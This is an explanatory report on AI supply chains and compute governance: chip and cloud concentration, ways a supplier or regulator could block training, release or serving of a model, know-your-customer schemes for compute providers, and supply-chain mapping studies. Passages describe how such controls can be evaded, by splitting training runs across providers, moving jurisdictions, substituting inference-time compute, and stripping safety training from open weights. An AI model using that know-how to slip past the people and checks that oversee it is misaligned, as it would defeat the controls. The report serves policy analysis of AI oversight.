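# Supply chains, compute dependence and the power to restrict or halt AI systems

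## What AI developers depend on and what it means to halt a system

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that provide the inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) models and bring the finished models to their users. It runs from the makers of chip-manufacturing machines to the online marketplaces where businesses buy access to chatbots. Most of the companies that develop the models, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, own relatively little of this chain. They rent most of their computing power (compute) from compute providers such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, whose data centres use chips from a handful of manufacturers.

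That dependence may affect how easily an AI model can be stopped. If a model turns out to be dangerous, or its developer fears that the next one will be, a regulator, a supplier or the developer itself may want to halt it. Having many suppliers could make this easier, because each has something to withhold, or harder, because the developer can switch between them and many firms earn money from the model. Which effect is stronger depends on who supplies what, how quickly the developer can replace a supplier, and what exactly is to be halted.

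A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. At the largest scale, it often takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests, usually in many copies at once. Deployment is the broader term for making a model available to the public, to chosen customers or to the developer's own staff. Training and serving use much the same hardware, but interrupting them affects different people. Users keep the model they already have if a training run stops, but if serving stops they lose a product on which they may have built a business.

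### From the chip machine to the user

The supply chain for Claude, the family of models that Anthropic sells, begins in the Netherlands with ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It depends heavily on two of them, Zeiss and Trumpf, and can raise its output only gradually, as heise online reported in *Lithography systems*. One machine takes about 18 months to build, according to the think tank MacroPolo. A second maker would take far longer to appear. China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and its firms are still trying to build their own equipment industry, according to *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, a blog post by the vendor LightSource.

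Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's Tensor Processing Units and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, according to a summary of its share prospectus in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. These four chip designers dominate the American market. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's chips alone make up over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. All four companies send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates about 90 percent of advanced chips. MacroPolo lists Samsung as the only other company making such chips in volume.

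TSMC also does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's working paper on the industry's concentration (Akimitsu, 2026). It is hard to say how long a newcomer would need to match TSMC, but TSMC's own expansion gives some idea. Industry figures used by Epoch AI show its packaging capacity growing from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging still held back the whole industry for part of those two years, even though TSMC was expanding a process it already knew.

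High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, comes from three firms: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. All three had effectively sold out by May 2026, which left customers little room to switch between them. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

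Chips run in data centres, which need electricity. Here the wait for a grid connection matters more than the number of suppliers. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. In the short run, a developer that loses a site can therefore realistically replace it only with somebody else's data centre that already has power.

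Compute providers receive the largest share of an AI developer's money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon held 28 percent of the whole cloud market, which includes websites and databases, while Microsoft held 20 percent and Google 15 percent, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, largely in chips it designed itself, which makes it the main exception to the rule that AI developers rent their compute.

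New cloud providers can still enter the market. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* records that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew from almost nothing to one of the ten largest cloud providers in two years. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed a series of agreements for capacity from SpaceX, so a developer with enough money can evidently add a provider within months. At first, however, the developer may get only a contract. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* cautioned investors that contracted capacity differs from capacity that has power and permits and is online.

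AI developers also depend on human labour. Data-labelling firms such as Scale AI and Mercor supply training data, much of it from workers who demonstrate a task or grade a model's answers, and other subcontractors test models. A reliable count of these firms is hard to find because many companies treat their suppliers' names as a strategic secret. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) gives the example of Sama, a labelling and content-moderation company whose contract with Meta became public only when outsiders traced it. The time needed to replace a subcontractor can also only be estimated roughly. The work requires people and software but no specialised facilities, so a developer can probably move it in weeks or months, unless the subcontractor has rare expertise or privileged access to the model.

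A business can buy Claude from Anthropic or through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If it uses a cloud account, the cloud company bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These cloud sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. App makers who build products on AI models have a fair choice of developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, about a dozen providers shared the traffic in July 2026, and the largest had 19 percent. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, includes a small survey of 18 people from 13 organisations. Of these respondents, 28 percent reported changing vendor over trust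 or compliance, and 78 percent had only a limited or partial view of their own supply chain.

### Dependency in series and in parallel

Akimitsu measures concentration in most of these layers on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is 10,000 times the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, with each share written as a fraction. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

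| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | about 10,000 | 1 |

There are fewer alternative suppliers at stages of the supply chain further from the user. How losing a supplier affects a developer also depends on how the inputs fit together. A dependency is in series when the system cannot work without the input, so losing its only source stops everything. A dependency is in parallel when several suppliers provide the same input interchangeably and the others can cover the loss of one.

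When a product requires every one of its inputs, a buyer cannot make up for a missing one by spending more. Gallium, for example, accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a steep rise in its price would hardly change what a chip costs. But China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply, and a chipmaker that cannot get the gallium its design requires cannot make the chip at any price. This is why Akimitsu sees the danger of a chokepoint (an input that few suppliers control and users cannot quickly replace) in lost supply.

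Anthropic built software that distributes work across the four families of chips, partly to rely less on any one supplier. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, Claude could in principle keep running at Google or Microsoft, as far as their spare capacity allowed. But the chips in all those data centres depend on TSMC, which depends on ASML, so Anthropic would still depend on both companies whichever cloud provider it used.

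The suppliers that AI developers cannot replace are poorly placed to halt AI systems in an emergency. If TSMC closed tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep running. TSMC fabricates processors roughly 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so deliveries would dwindle over several months while developers went on training and serving models with the chips they had. A compute provider could shut a customer's account in a day, but it has competitors, and the customer may already use one of them.

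### Four kinds of stop

People who speak of stopping an AI system can mean quite different things, and the suppliers who matter differ accordingly.

*Blocking training* stops developers from creating a new model or improving an existing one. Control over hardware is most effective here. A large training run uses many chips, which makes it detectable, and Sastry and colleagues point out that the owner of physical chips can exclude a user from them. Blocking training does not stop people from using models that already exist.

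*Blocking release* lets training finish but keeps the model from customers. The weights remain on servers the developer controls, where a thief might copy them. The developer's staff may also keep using the model unless the block covers internal deployment. An outsider who wants to block a release also has to know that the model exists, and to a supplier, serving a new model to a few hundred employees looks much like any other use of rented chips.

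*Withdrawing a released model* means no longer serving it to users. Withdrawing a Claude model would remove it from Anthropic's own service and from the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and every app that uses it would have to switch to another model or go without. The weights still exist, so the developer can restore the service later.

*Limiting who may use a model* leaves it running but shuts out certain people, countries or purposes. This is a restriction rather than a halt, which stops training or deployment outright. Its effectiveness depends on how well someone knows who the customers are, and when the model is sold through a marketplace, the cloud company bills them.

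All four measures depend on somebody still controlling the weights. Some developers publish theirs as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines. Sastry and colleagues explain that this is so hard to undo because a trained model is easy to share and one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else's, whereas a chip is a physical object that one owner can deny to another. Once copies are circulating, a block on training or release comes too late, and taking down the original download page leaves the copies intact. A limit on users can't be enforced against people running private copies, because they have no account with the developer.

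Developers lose control of model weights once they are public, whether or not they meant to publish them. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto public sites, including GitHub and Hugging Face, in 2023, and Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre list the leak as a case of uncontrolled spread. Open-weight models are also widely used. Chinese ones accounted for about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu, who cautions that one routing service does not represent the whole market. Large models still need powerful hardware, so a compute provider that refuses to host one may put it out of reach for many users, but the refusal does not recover copies that have already spread.

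### Leverage and its obstacles

On a hopeful reading, developers' dependence on suppliers gives outsiders places to intervene. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that dependencies create power because whoever controls a scarce input can set the terms of access to it. Muldoon and colleagues see the same bottlenecks as openings for regulation. A government that cannot inspect a developer's code might still be able to regulate the firm that supplies power to its servers, and a provider with its own safety concerns could refuse to rent out chips.

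However, the developer can and does rearrange its suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres. Partners will still provide the buildings and electricity, but Anthropic would depend less on cloud companies that compete with it.

Dispersal also makes it less clear who should act. Cen and colleagues note that responsibility for a system fragments when many organisations jointly produce and deploy it. Each organisation can reasonably believe that a better-informed one will act, since the labelling firm saw only its batch of data, the compute provider saw only a customer's workload, and the app maker may never have seen the model's test results.

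A halt would also cost some of a developer's business partners money. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds roughly 9 percent of it. It also sells Anthropic compute, under a contract that requires Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, and takes a fee when its own customers buy Claude. If Claude were withdrawn, Amazon would lose those fees and probably part of the value of its stake. But Amazon also offers its own AI models, and might gain some of the customers who had used Claude. Google has the same mix of interests, so a cloud company that cut off a developer on safety grounds would have to persuade people that it was not simply removing a competitor.

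## The theoretical case that suppliers can enforce limits on AI

A handful of papers from 2023 and 2024 developed the idea of restraining AI developers through their suppliers. The broadest is by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They argue that, of a model's three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute), compute is the easiest for a government to control. Compute is detectable because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. The chip industry is also very concentrated. Data and algorithms lack most of these properties.

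Sastry and colleagues were mainly concerned with training. To stop a model that already has users, a regulator needs the same properties to hold for serving the model, but they are weaker there.

### Four properties, for training and for serving

A large training run is hard to hide. In 2024 a leading cluster held tens of thousands of chips, and one that Amazon had announced, with 20,000 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Such a building needs permits and a power supply, and usually shows up on satellite images. Running trained models, known as inference, takes more compute in total than training them. Google attributed 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use to inference in each year from 2019 to 2021. But a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. An inspector could hardly miss a service with millions of users, but might never find a stolen copy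 running in an ordinary data centre. Even when a building is visible, an outsider can't tell which model is running inside, so the regulator still depends on the owner to report it.

The owner of a chip can disconnect it from the network or cut its power whether it is training a model or serving one. A developer that loses its chips during training has to find another large cluster to continue, and few exist. Serving is easier to resume, because the developer needs only its weights and, for each copy of the model, a few dozen chips somewhere else. Disconnecting enough chips to stop a training run may therefore only reduce the number of copies a developer can serve.

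Measuring compute is also more informative for training. The size of a run, in operations, is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the duration. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. Using the peak speed that Sastry and colleagues give for this chip, 990 trillion operations a second, the number is closer to 40,000, but no provider could overlook an order of either size.

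A regulator can measure inference compute in the same units, but the total mostly reflects how many people use a model and how long it works on each answer. A million requests for recipes use far more compute than one request that helps somebody design a pathogen. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the 10²⁶ threshold in a since-revoked American executive order, and the looser British benchmarks, and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

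Concentration among chipmakers such as TSMC gives control only over new chips, so it can hold back a larger training run but not a model already in service. Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposal for one or more governments to buy most of the leading chips and release them at a chosen pace. They note that such a reserve would slow progress without reversing it, because it would leave existing compute untouched.

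The four properties thus make a good case for blocking training and a weaker one for withdrawing a popular model, and they help little in finding a hidden copy. Sastry and colleagues accept much of this, and it is one reason they want control over training. They argue that rules on deployment alone would miss stolen and leaked copies, and that a dangerous model could do harm even if only its developer's staff used it.

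### What a compute provider could do

Governments already use private companies to police other people's conduct. Banks check where money comes from, and airlines verify passengers' identities and turn some passengers away. Heim and colleagues propose using compute providers in a similar way, with four roles: securing, recording, verifying and enforcing.

*Securing* means protecting a developer's weights and other secrets against theft. This matters for a halt because nobody can withdraw a model that thieves are running elsewhere. Heim and colleagues think the larger providers' usual protection, combined with the customer's own, is probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but not persistent, well-funded experts.

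*Recording* is the easiest of the four because providers already do it. They need to know which chips a customer had, for how long and in what arrangement so that they can send a bill. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often also collect more detailed technical data to run their services better.

*Verifying* goes further, since the provider checks who the customer is and whether the customer has described its work truthfully. A training run is recognisable because many chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another, with little traffic to the outside. In one set of experiments, software that learned such patterns from a public collection of more than 3,000 computing jobs identified AI work with 95 percent accuracy, across ten types of model. Those results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers mostly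 ran the jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware. Even an error rate of 5 percent may be too high when each false alarm means reporting a customer to the government. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

*Enforcing* means limiting or ending a customer's access. The provider can cut the customer off, ration chips, or delay a job until the developer shows that it has the necessary approval, much as a bank delays a suspicious payment. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible. In 2024 they considered it impossible to cut off one particular model unless the provider looked at the customer's code or data, although further technical work might change that.

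Without the developer's help, a cloud provider that wants to stop one dangerous model may have to shut down the developer's safe models as well. This makes the threat more powerful but harder to carry out, since hospitals and software firms may rely on those other models. Cloud marketplaces are an exception, because the provider lists each model by name and can remove one from sale without inspecting anybody's code. That would end sales through the marketplace but leave the developer's own service running.

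Sastry and colleagues would rather not let providers decide when to cut off a customer, because providers make money by granting access. Instead, a regulator would set the conditions, such as an independent audit before any large deployment, and the provider would apply them. This would also make the provider's legal obligations clear, whereas a provider acting on its own judgement risks a dispute with a large customer.

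Ansari has since examined how much of this is practical, rating twenty methods in each of two papers. In the April 2026 paper, on hardware, Ansari rates billing records as usable today, and workload classification as usable with honest customers but still needing development to withstand dishonest ones. In the September paper, on serving, Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty methods already have some commercial technology behind them, but this assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have limited skill. None of the methods was adequate against a state that ran a model itself and wanted to evade control. The ratings are judgements based on published documents, not trials. A second person re-rated seven of the serving methods, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

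### The know-your-customer scheme

The most detailed version of the proposal was published a year before these general arguments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrows from the rules that require banks to identify their clients.

1. The government sets a threshold of accumulated compute, at first near the amount that trained the largest models of the day, and reviews it regularly with the industry.
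2. Each provider tracks its customers' chip-hours, which it already does for billing, and converts them into operations. Warnings go off at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, and checks the details against official registers. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing these checks loses access.
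4. The customer states what it wants the compute for. The provider watches for usage that doesn't fit, such as a pattern typical of training from a customer that had spoken only of deployment.
5. The provider compares the customer with a list of high-risk features that the government has drawn up, and reports any match. Unexplained funding would count, as would a request for far more compute than leading models need.
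6. The provider keeps its records for later investigations and shares information with other providers to catch evasion. If the government finds a violation, it can direct the provider to pause or end the service.

Few companies would notice the scheme. Most customers use far less compute than the threshold and a handful use far more, so borderline cases should be rare. Anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the largest orders in advance.

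The history of bank reporting rules suggests how enforcement through suppliers might fail. American banks had a legal duty to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but compliance stayed low until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, and so did evasion. Because the duty applied only to transactions above $10,000, customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among several providers to stay below the threshold at each.

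Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to evade a compute threshold by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times the compute of the last one. If the threshold lies just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next run among more than ten providers to stay under it everywhere, and few providers have enough capacity. Splitting a run also makes it slower and more expensive. The argument has less force against a developer that moves its work openly instead of trying to hide it. As Ansari points out in the hardware paper, a customer that one provider refuses can take its business to others, or to another jurisdiction. Anthropic already has contracts with several large providers, so it would not need to find a new one.

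Egan and Heim's scheme establishes who is renting the chips, which is useful when the customer might be a shell company or a foreign military laboratory. The provider already knows who OpenAI and Anthropic are, and either company would presumably pass every check. To halt one of their models, a government would need a further rule specifying when a known and legitimate customer must lose access. Egan and Heim acknowledge that such restrictions must come from other legal powers, which their scheme would enforce. They also exclude serving models to users from the scheme.

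Later proposals are meant to fill these gaps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body require large cloud companies everywhere to refuse above-threshold compute to unverified users, and that regulators inspect the companies' records. Ansari's September paper describes a practical difficulty with serving finished models. Training customers are few and sign long contracts, whereas requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other software. Governments have hardly tried any of this; the revoked American order called for identity checks only on foreign customers.

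### Sold chips and rented chips

Egan and Heim also prefer controlling access to compute over controlling chip sales, because a seller can refuse only before the sale. Afterward, it can't recall the chips or determine their use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A company that rents out the same chips can see how much compute each customer uses and can reduce or end access at any time.

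Egan and Heim advise against tightening US export controls with a complete ban on Chinese customers renting chips abroad, partly because the US government can still cut off customers that rent American compute. A ban would give those customers more reason to build or buy capacity that the US government cannot cut off. A government can therefore gain more influence by keeping a customer dependent than by refusing to supply it, provided that it is willing to cut the customer off when it matters.

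Renting out chips gives a provider only limited control over a developer. The provider can stop the computation by ending the contract, but it can't retrieve anything the developer has already taken away, including the weights of a finished model. And it can only switch off chips it operates, so it loses this power if the developer buys its own.

Engineers could in principle design chips that can still be restricted after they are sold. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip with a digital licence that a regulator would renew from time to time; if the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. The manufacturer would keep some control even if the chip changed owners. But hackers might exploit the same mechanism to disable a great deal of computing at once. The technology is also not close to widespread use. Ansari cites estimates that meters built into chips, a related device, would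 take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. For now, a supplier that wants to enforce limits must either refuse to sell chips or rent out access that it can later cut off.

### What the number of suppliers changes

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates why having many suppliers can make an AI system either easier or harder to stop.

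Suppose that an AI system has five suppliers, and that each would independently refuse to supply it on safety grounds with probability 0.1. If the system needs all five (a dependency in series), it stops when at least one refuses, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If any one of the five can sustain the system (a dependency in parallel), it stops only when all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent.

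With ten suppliers instead of five, the first figure rises to about 65 percent and the second falls to one in ten billion. We therefore learn almost nothing from the number of suppliers a developer has until we know whether they can replace one another.

A real supply chain combines both kinds. Suppose the developer can use any of five compute providers, but all of them buy from a single chip manufacturer, which would also refuse with probability 0.1. The chance that a refusal stops the system is then almost exactly 10 percent, and practically all of it comes from the manufacturer. However, the calculation leaves out the months it would take for the manufacturer's refusal to have any effect.

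Now suppose that a government can order all five providers to stop, that there is a 5 percent chance it would do so, and that they would obey. For the system that any one provider can sustain, the chance of a stop rises from 0.001 percent to about 5 percent. For the system that needs all five, it rises from 41 percent to about 44 percent. Spare suppliers protect a developer because they are unlikely to fail together, but a single order would stop them all at once. Adding more providers would not reduce that risk if they would obey the order too.

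All of this depends on the order binding every provider. If one of the five is in a country where the order has no force, and still refuses only with probability 0.1, the chance of a stop drops from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. Heim and colleagues worry that this could happen in practice, because strict rules in one country may push developers and providers to another. As one remedy, they consider selling advanced chips only to countries that impose the same duties on their compute providers. This would use the scarce supplier at the top of the chain to constrain the interchangeable ones below it. They warn that the policy could damage the American chip industry, and that it works only as long as the United States and its allies stay ahead in chipmaking.

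Providers' decisions may be connected even without an order. They read the same test results and fear the same lawsuits, so one refusal could lead to others. The figure of 0.001 percent is therefore probably too low for an alarm that everybody takes seriously. But the providers all earn money from the same customer, which may make each of them less likely to refuse.

Providers differ in size, so losing one may leave the developer with part of its capacity. The example so far has left this out by treating each provider as either enough or not enough to keep the system going. Suppose the developer rents 100 units of compute from five providers, which supply 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 units, and its software runs equally well on all their chips. It uses 40 units for serving and 60 for training. If capacity falls, it protects serving first, because its customers pay for that.

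| Provider lost | Units left | Units for serving | Units for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| The smallest | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| The largest | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The two largest | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the largest provider withdraws, training falls by five-sixths, but customers notice no change. The service shrinks only if the second-largest provider also withdraws, and even then three-quarters of it remains.

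Training may suffer more than these totals suggest, because a large run works best on chips that are close together and have fast connections. If a run needs 30 units in one place, losing the largest provider ends it, because the next largest has only 20. The developer could not continue the run even if it disconnected all its customers. Better methods of training across distant data centres would weaken this effect.

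A single large provider may therefore be able to block the next model, at least for a while, but not to withdraw the present one. Its refusal would be of some help if the dangerous model is still in training, but not if that model is already on the market.

### Objections and replies

Every year researchers find ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute, and each dollar buys more compute. A threshold that covers a dangerous model today may miss an equally dangerous one in three years. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, as long as additional compute keeps improving them. New abilities would then appear first among a few developers whom a regulator can watch. This is a good reply if the purpose is to monitor the leading developers, but it is much weaker if danger begins at a fixed level of ability, because the number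 of people who can afford to reach that level keeps growing. Some specialised systems already need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed.

Developers can also make up for less training with more computation when the model is used. A model may improve its answers by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Ansari's September paper gives a hypothetical case in which an ability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training needs only 10²⁴ when the model compensates in this way, well below the European threshold. The extra computation still has to run on somebody's chips, so a provider might notice it, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that it would. Searching for weaknesses in software, for example,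 may take a lot of computation, but it is uncertain whether misuse would stand out from other customers' heavy workloads.

Defenders of the theory concede more about models with open weights. After Meta published Llama 2 Chat, researchers removed its safety training with $200 and a single graphics processor, and the altered model answered most harmful requests. A few large cloud companies can't police activity on such a small scale, and Ansari cites work suggesting that capable open models make control through these companies partly obsolete. Suppliers can still exert control before publication, while the model is training on a large cluster, and afterwards over anyone who offers it as a service to large numbers of people. A provider can apply its own restrictions to such a service even if someone has removed the model's built-in safeguards.

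Privacy is a separate difficulty, because a provider with the power to act may not be allowed to inspect what its customers are doing. Cloud companies promise not to inspect their customers' data, and some sell "confidential computing", which is meant to make inspection technically impossible. Egan and Heim answer that their scheme needs only billing information and concerns a small number of large companies. Heim and colleagues add that European data protection law is stricter about individuals than about companies. Both points are fair for training models, but serving them involves the questions and documents of millions of people. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts that monitoring at that scale would be legal or commercially viable, even with privacy-protecting techniques. It also cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think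 tank, for the view that customer checks at cloud providers conflict with privacy rules.

Billing data can show that a customer used an enormous amount of compute in March, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. A provider that respects its customers' privacy must learn that from someone else, such as the developer, an independent tester or a regulator. The provider can therefore carry out a decision to halt, but is badly placed to recognise when one is needed.

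A developer that owns its data centres has no outside compute provider that could refuse to serve it. Google is the largest example, and Anthropic also plans to set up its own sites. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal supply of compute like a sale, so that the same duties applied. They recognise that a company can hardly be expected to report itself, and suggest protection for whistleblowers and direct inspection by the regulator. These measures may well be sensible, but they amount to ordinary regulation of the developer and lack the theory's special advantage, which is an independent company able to cut off the compute.

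Many nominally independent providers have a stake in the developers they serve. Heim and colleagues mention Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, which the US Federal Trade Commission began to examine in January 2024. They write that when a provider and a developer both profit from rapid progress, they have unusually strong reasons to collude in false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny and rules to keep the two companies sufficiently separate. Competition law might also limit the closest partnerships.

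A provider that also competes with the developer is instead tempted to be too strict. Formal conditions for a cut-off would help against both temptations, as would the appeal process in Heim and colleagues' outline. If a regulator makes the decision under published rules, the provider's interests have less influence on it. But they can still affect what the regulator learns, since much of its information would come from the provider's records.

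## Studies that map AI supply chains and who answers for what

Whether a supplier could stop an AI developer depends on who else could supply that developer, and until recently nobody had systematically recorded which companies supply which. Analysts and investors have drawn charts of the industry for more than a decade, but these mostly sort companies into categories. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk about a Stanford project, Cen (2025) gave four reasons for mapping the links between companies: to find chokepoints, to see where market power accumulates, to trace responsibility for harms, and to follow the movement of staff. The team used only public sources so that gaps in the data would show what companies ought to disclose.

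### From products to companies

Earlier maps mostly showed links between products. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Liao and Liang, 2023) described a way to record which datasets, models and applications depend on one another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg later traced such dependencies among two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Muldoon and colleagues followed ChatGPT from its infrastructure to electronic waste. Such maps can show that a hospital's software is built on a particular language model, but usually not which company could cut off its computing power.

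*AI Supply Chains*, a conference paper by Aspen Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), is more abstract. It represents a supply chain as a graph in which an arrow runs from each model or dataset to anything built from it. The paper doesn't count firms or cover compute, so it can't be used to measure how concentrated the industry is. It contributes definitions of what goes wrong when control is spread over many organisations.

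The finished Stanford map contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links between them. To build it, Cen and colleagues started with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for their deals and partnerships in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted relationships between organisations, including who supplied whom, from more than 13,000 documents, and the team removed unclear entries and rarely mentioned names. There are fewer distinct relationships than links, because a relationship that recurs in the news is counted once for each month it appears.

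The team checked 50 random entries against their sources. Forty-five were fully correct, and one wrongly listed an existing relationship as a proposal. The team could not check the other four, in some cases because the page had disappeared. The recorded links seem to be mostly real, but the check can't measure how many the search missed. About 80 percent of the links are each supported by a single document.

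### Concentration and single points of failure

Cen and colleagues calculated how unevenly companies share these links.

| Part of the network | Companies | Links held by the top tenth of companies | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links between companies | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

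The last column uses the same formula as Akimitsu's figures for individual layers of the supply chain. It makes compute and hardware look about as concentrated as a market of 18 equal companies, whereas Akimitsu's market shares gave the equivalent of 1.2 companies for advanced packaging and one for EUV machines. Both results can be right, because the map's category mixes chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies, and a company's weight depends on how often its dealings are in the news. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would have shown more concentration. A chokepoint may therefore not stand out on such a map, since an irreplaceable supplier may have few customers and little reason to issue press releases.

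The rankings of individual companies have the same weakness. The team looked for companies that connect otherwise separate clusters of the compute network, since the failure of one could affect several clusters. Nvidia came first with 165 such connections, although it depends on both TSMC, which came eighth with 27, and ASML, which was not in the top ten. OpenAI, which is mainly a customer, ranked just above TSMC. A second calculation accounts for who supplies whom and places TSMC furthest upstream among organisations with at least 50 links. The chip company Groq and the data-centre company Crusoe come next, but customers can find alternatives to both, so even a good measure of who is upstream doesn't identify irreplaceable suppliers.

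Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, but the evidence for a trend is weaker than their conclusion implies. The share of links held by the top tenth of companies grew over the whole period. However, the number of equal companies that would produce the same level of concentration also grew, which normally indicates less concentration. Both can happen when the largest companies make more deals while many small ones join the network.

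Data work is the least concentrated part of the map, but competing developers still share contractors. According to press reports in the dataset, Scale AI had prepared or labelled data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta by June 2025. That month Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company, so a competitor of the other three now part-owned a firm that had handled their training data. Losing a data contractor could delay a developer's next model, but it would not interrupt the models already in service.

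The map also contains financial loops. Microsoft invested in G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which buys cloud services from Microsoft. Every company in this loop stands to lose money if OpenAI has to withdraw its models.

### Who can see a fault, stop it and repair it

No organisation in an AI supply chain sees all of it. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that depends on one company's software to scan applications, another's to extract the text, and a third's to predict how good the candidates are. The company that sells the tool knows its direct supplier but may know nothing about the others. If two of the suppliers used the same dataset, the tool could be overconfident about people who resemble those in the data, and nobody would know to watch for this.

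To study what happens to information along the chain, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues suppose that the law requires the last company to explain its decisions. An explanation here is an estimate of how much each input influenced the result. The company can't examine its suppliers' models, so it has to combine their explanations with its own, and each contains some error. The researchers prove that the total error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In simplified form, if each further company multiplies the error by a factor C greater than 1, a chain of d companies multiplies the original error by C^(d−1). If C were 1.5, for example, a chain of five companies would make the error about five times as large. The full result also includes the new errors that each company adds.

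Simulations with neural networks gave similar results. Explanations became less accurate as the chains grew longer or each model drew on more suppliers. People who followed these explanations to get a better decision also had to change more than if they had followed an explanation of the whole system. The networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, so we don't know how large the effect is in real products. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues advise caution about passing any kind of information along a supply chain. This would presumably include a warning to a compute provider that a model is dangerous.

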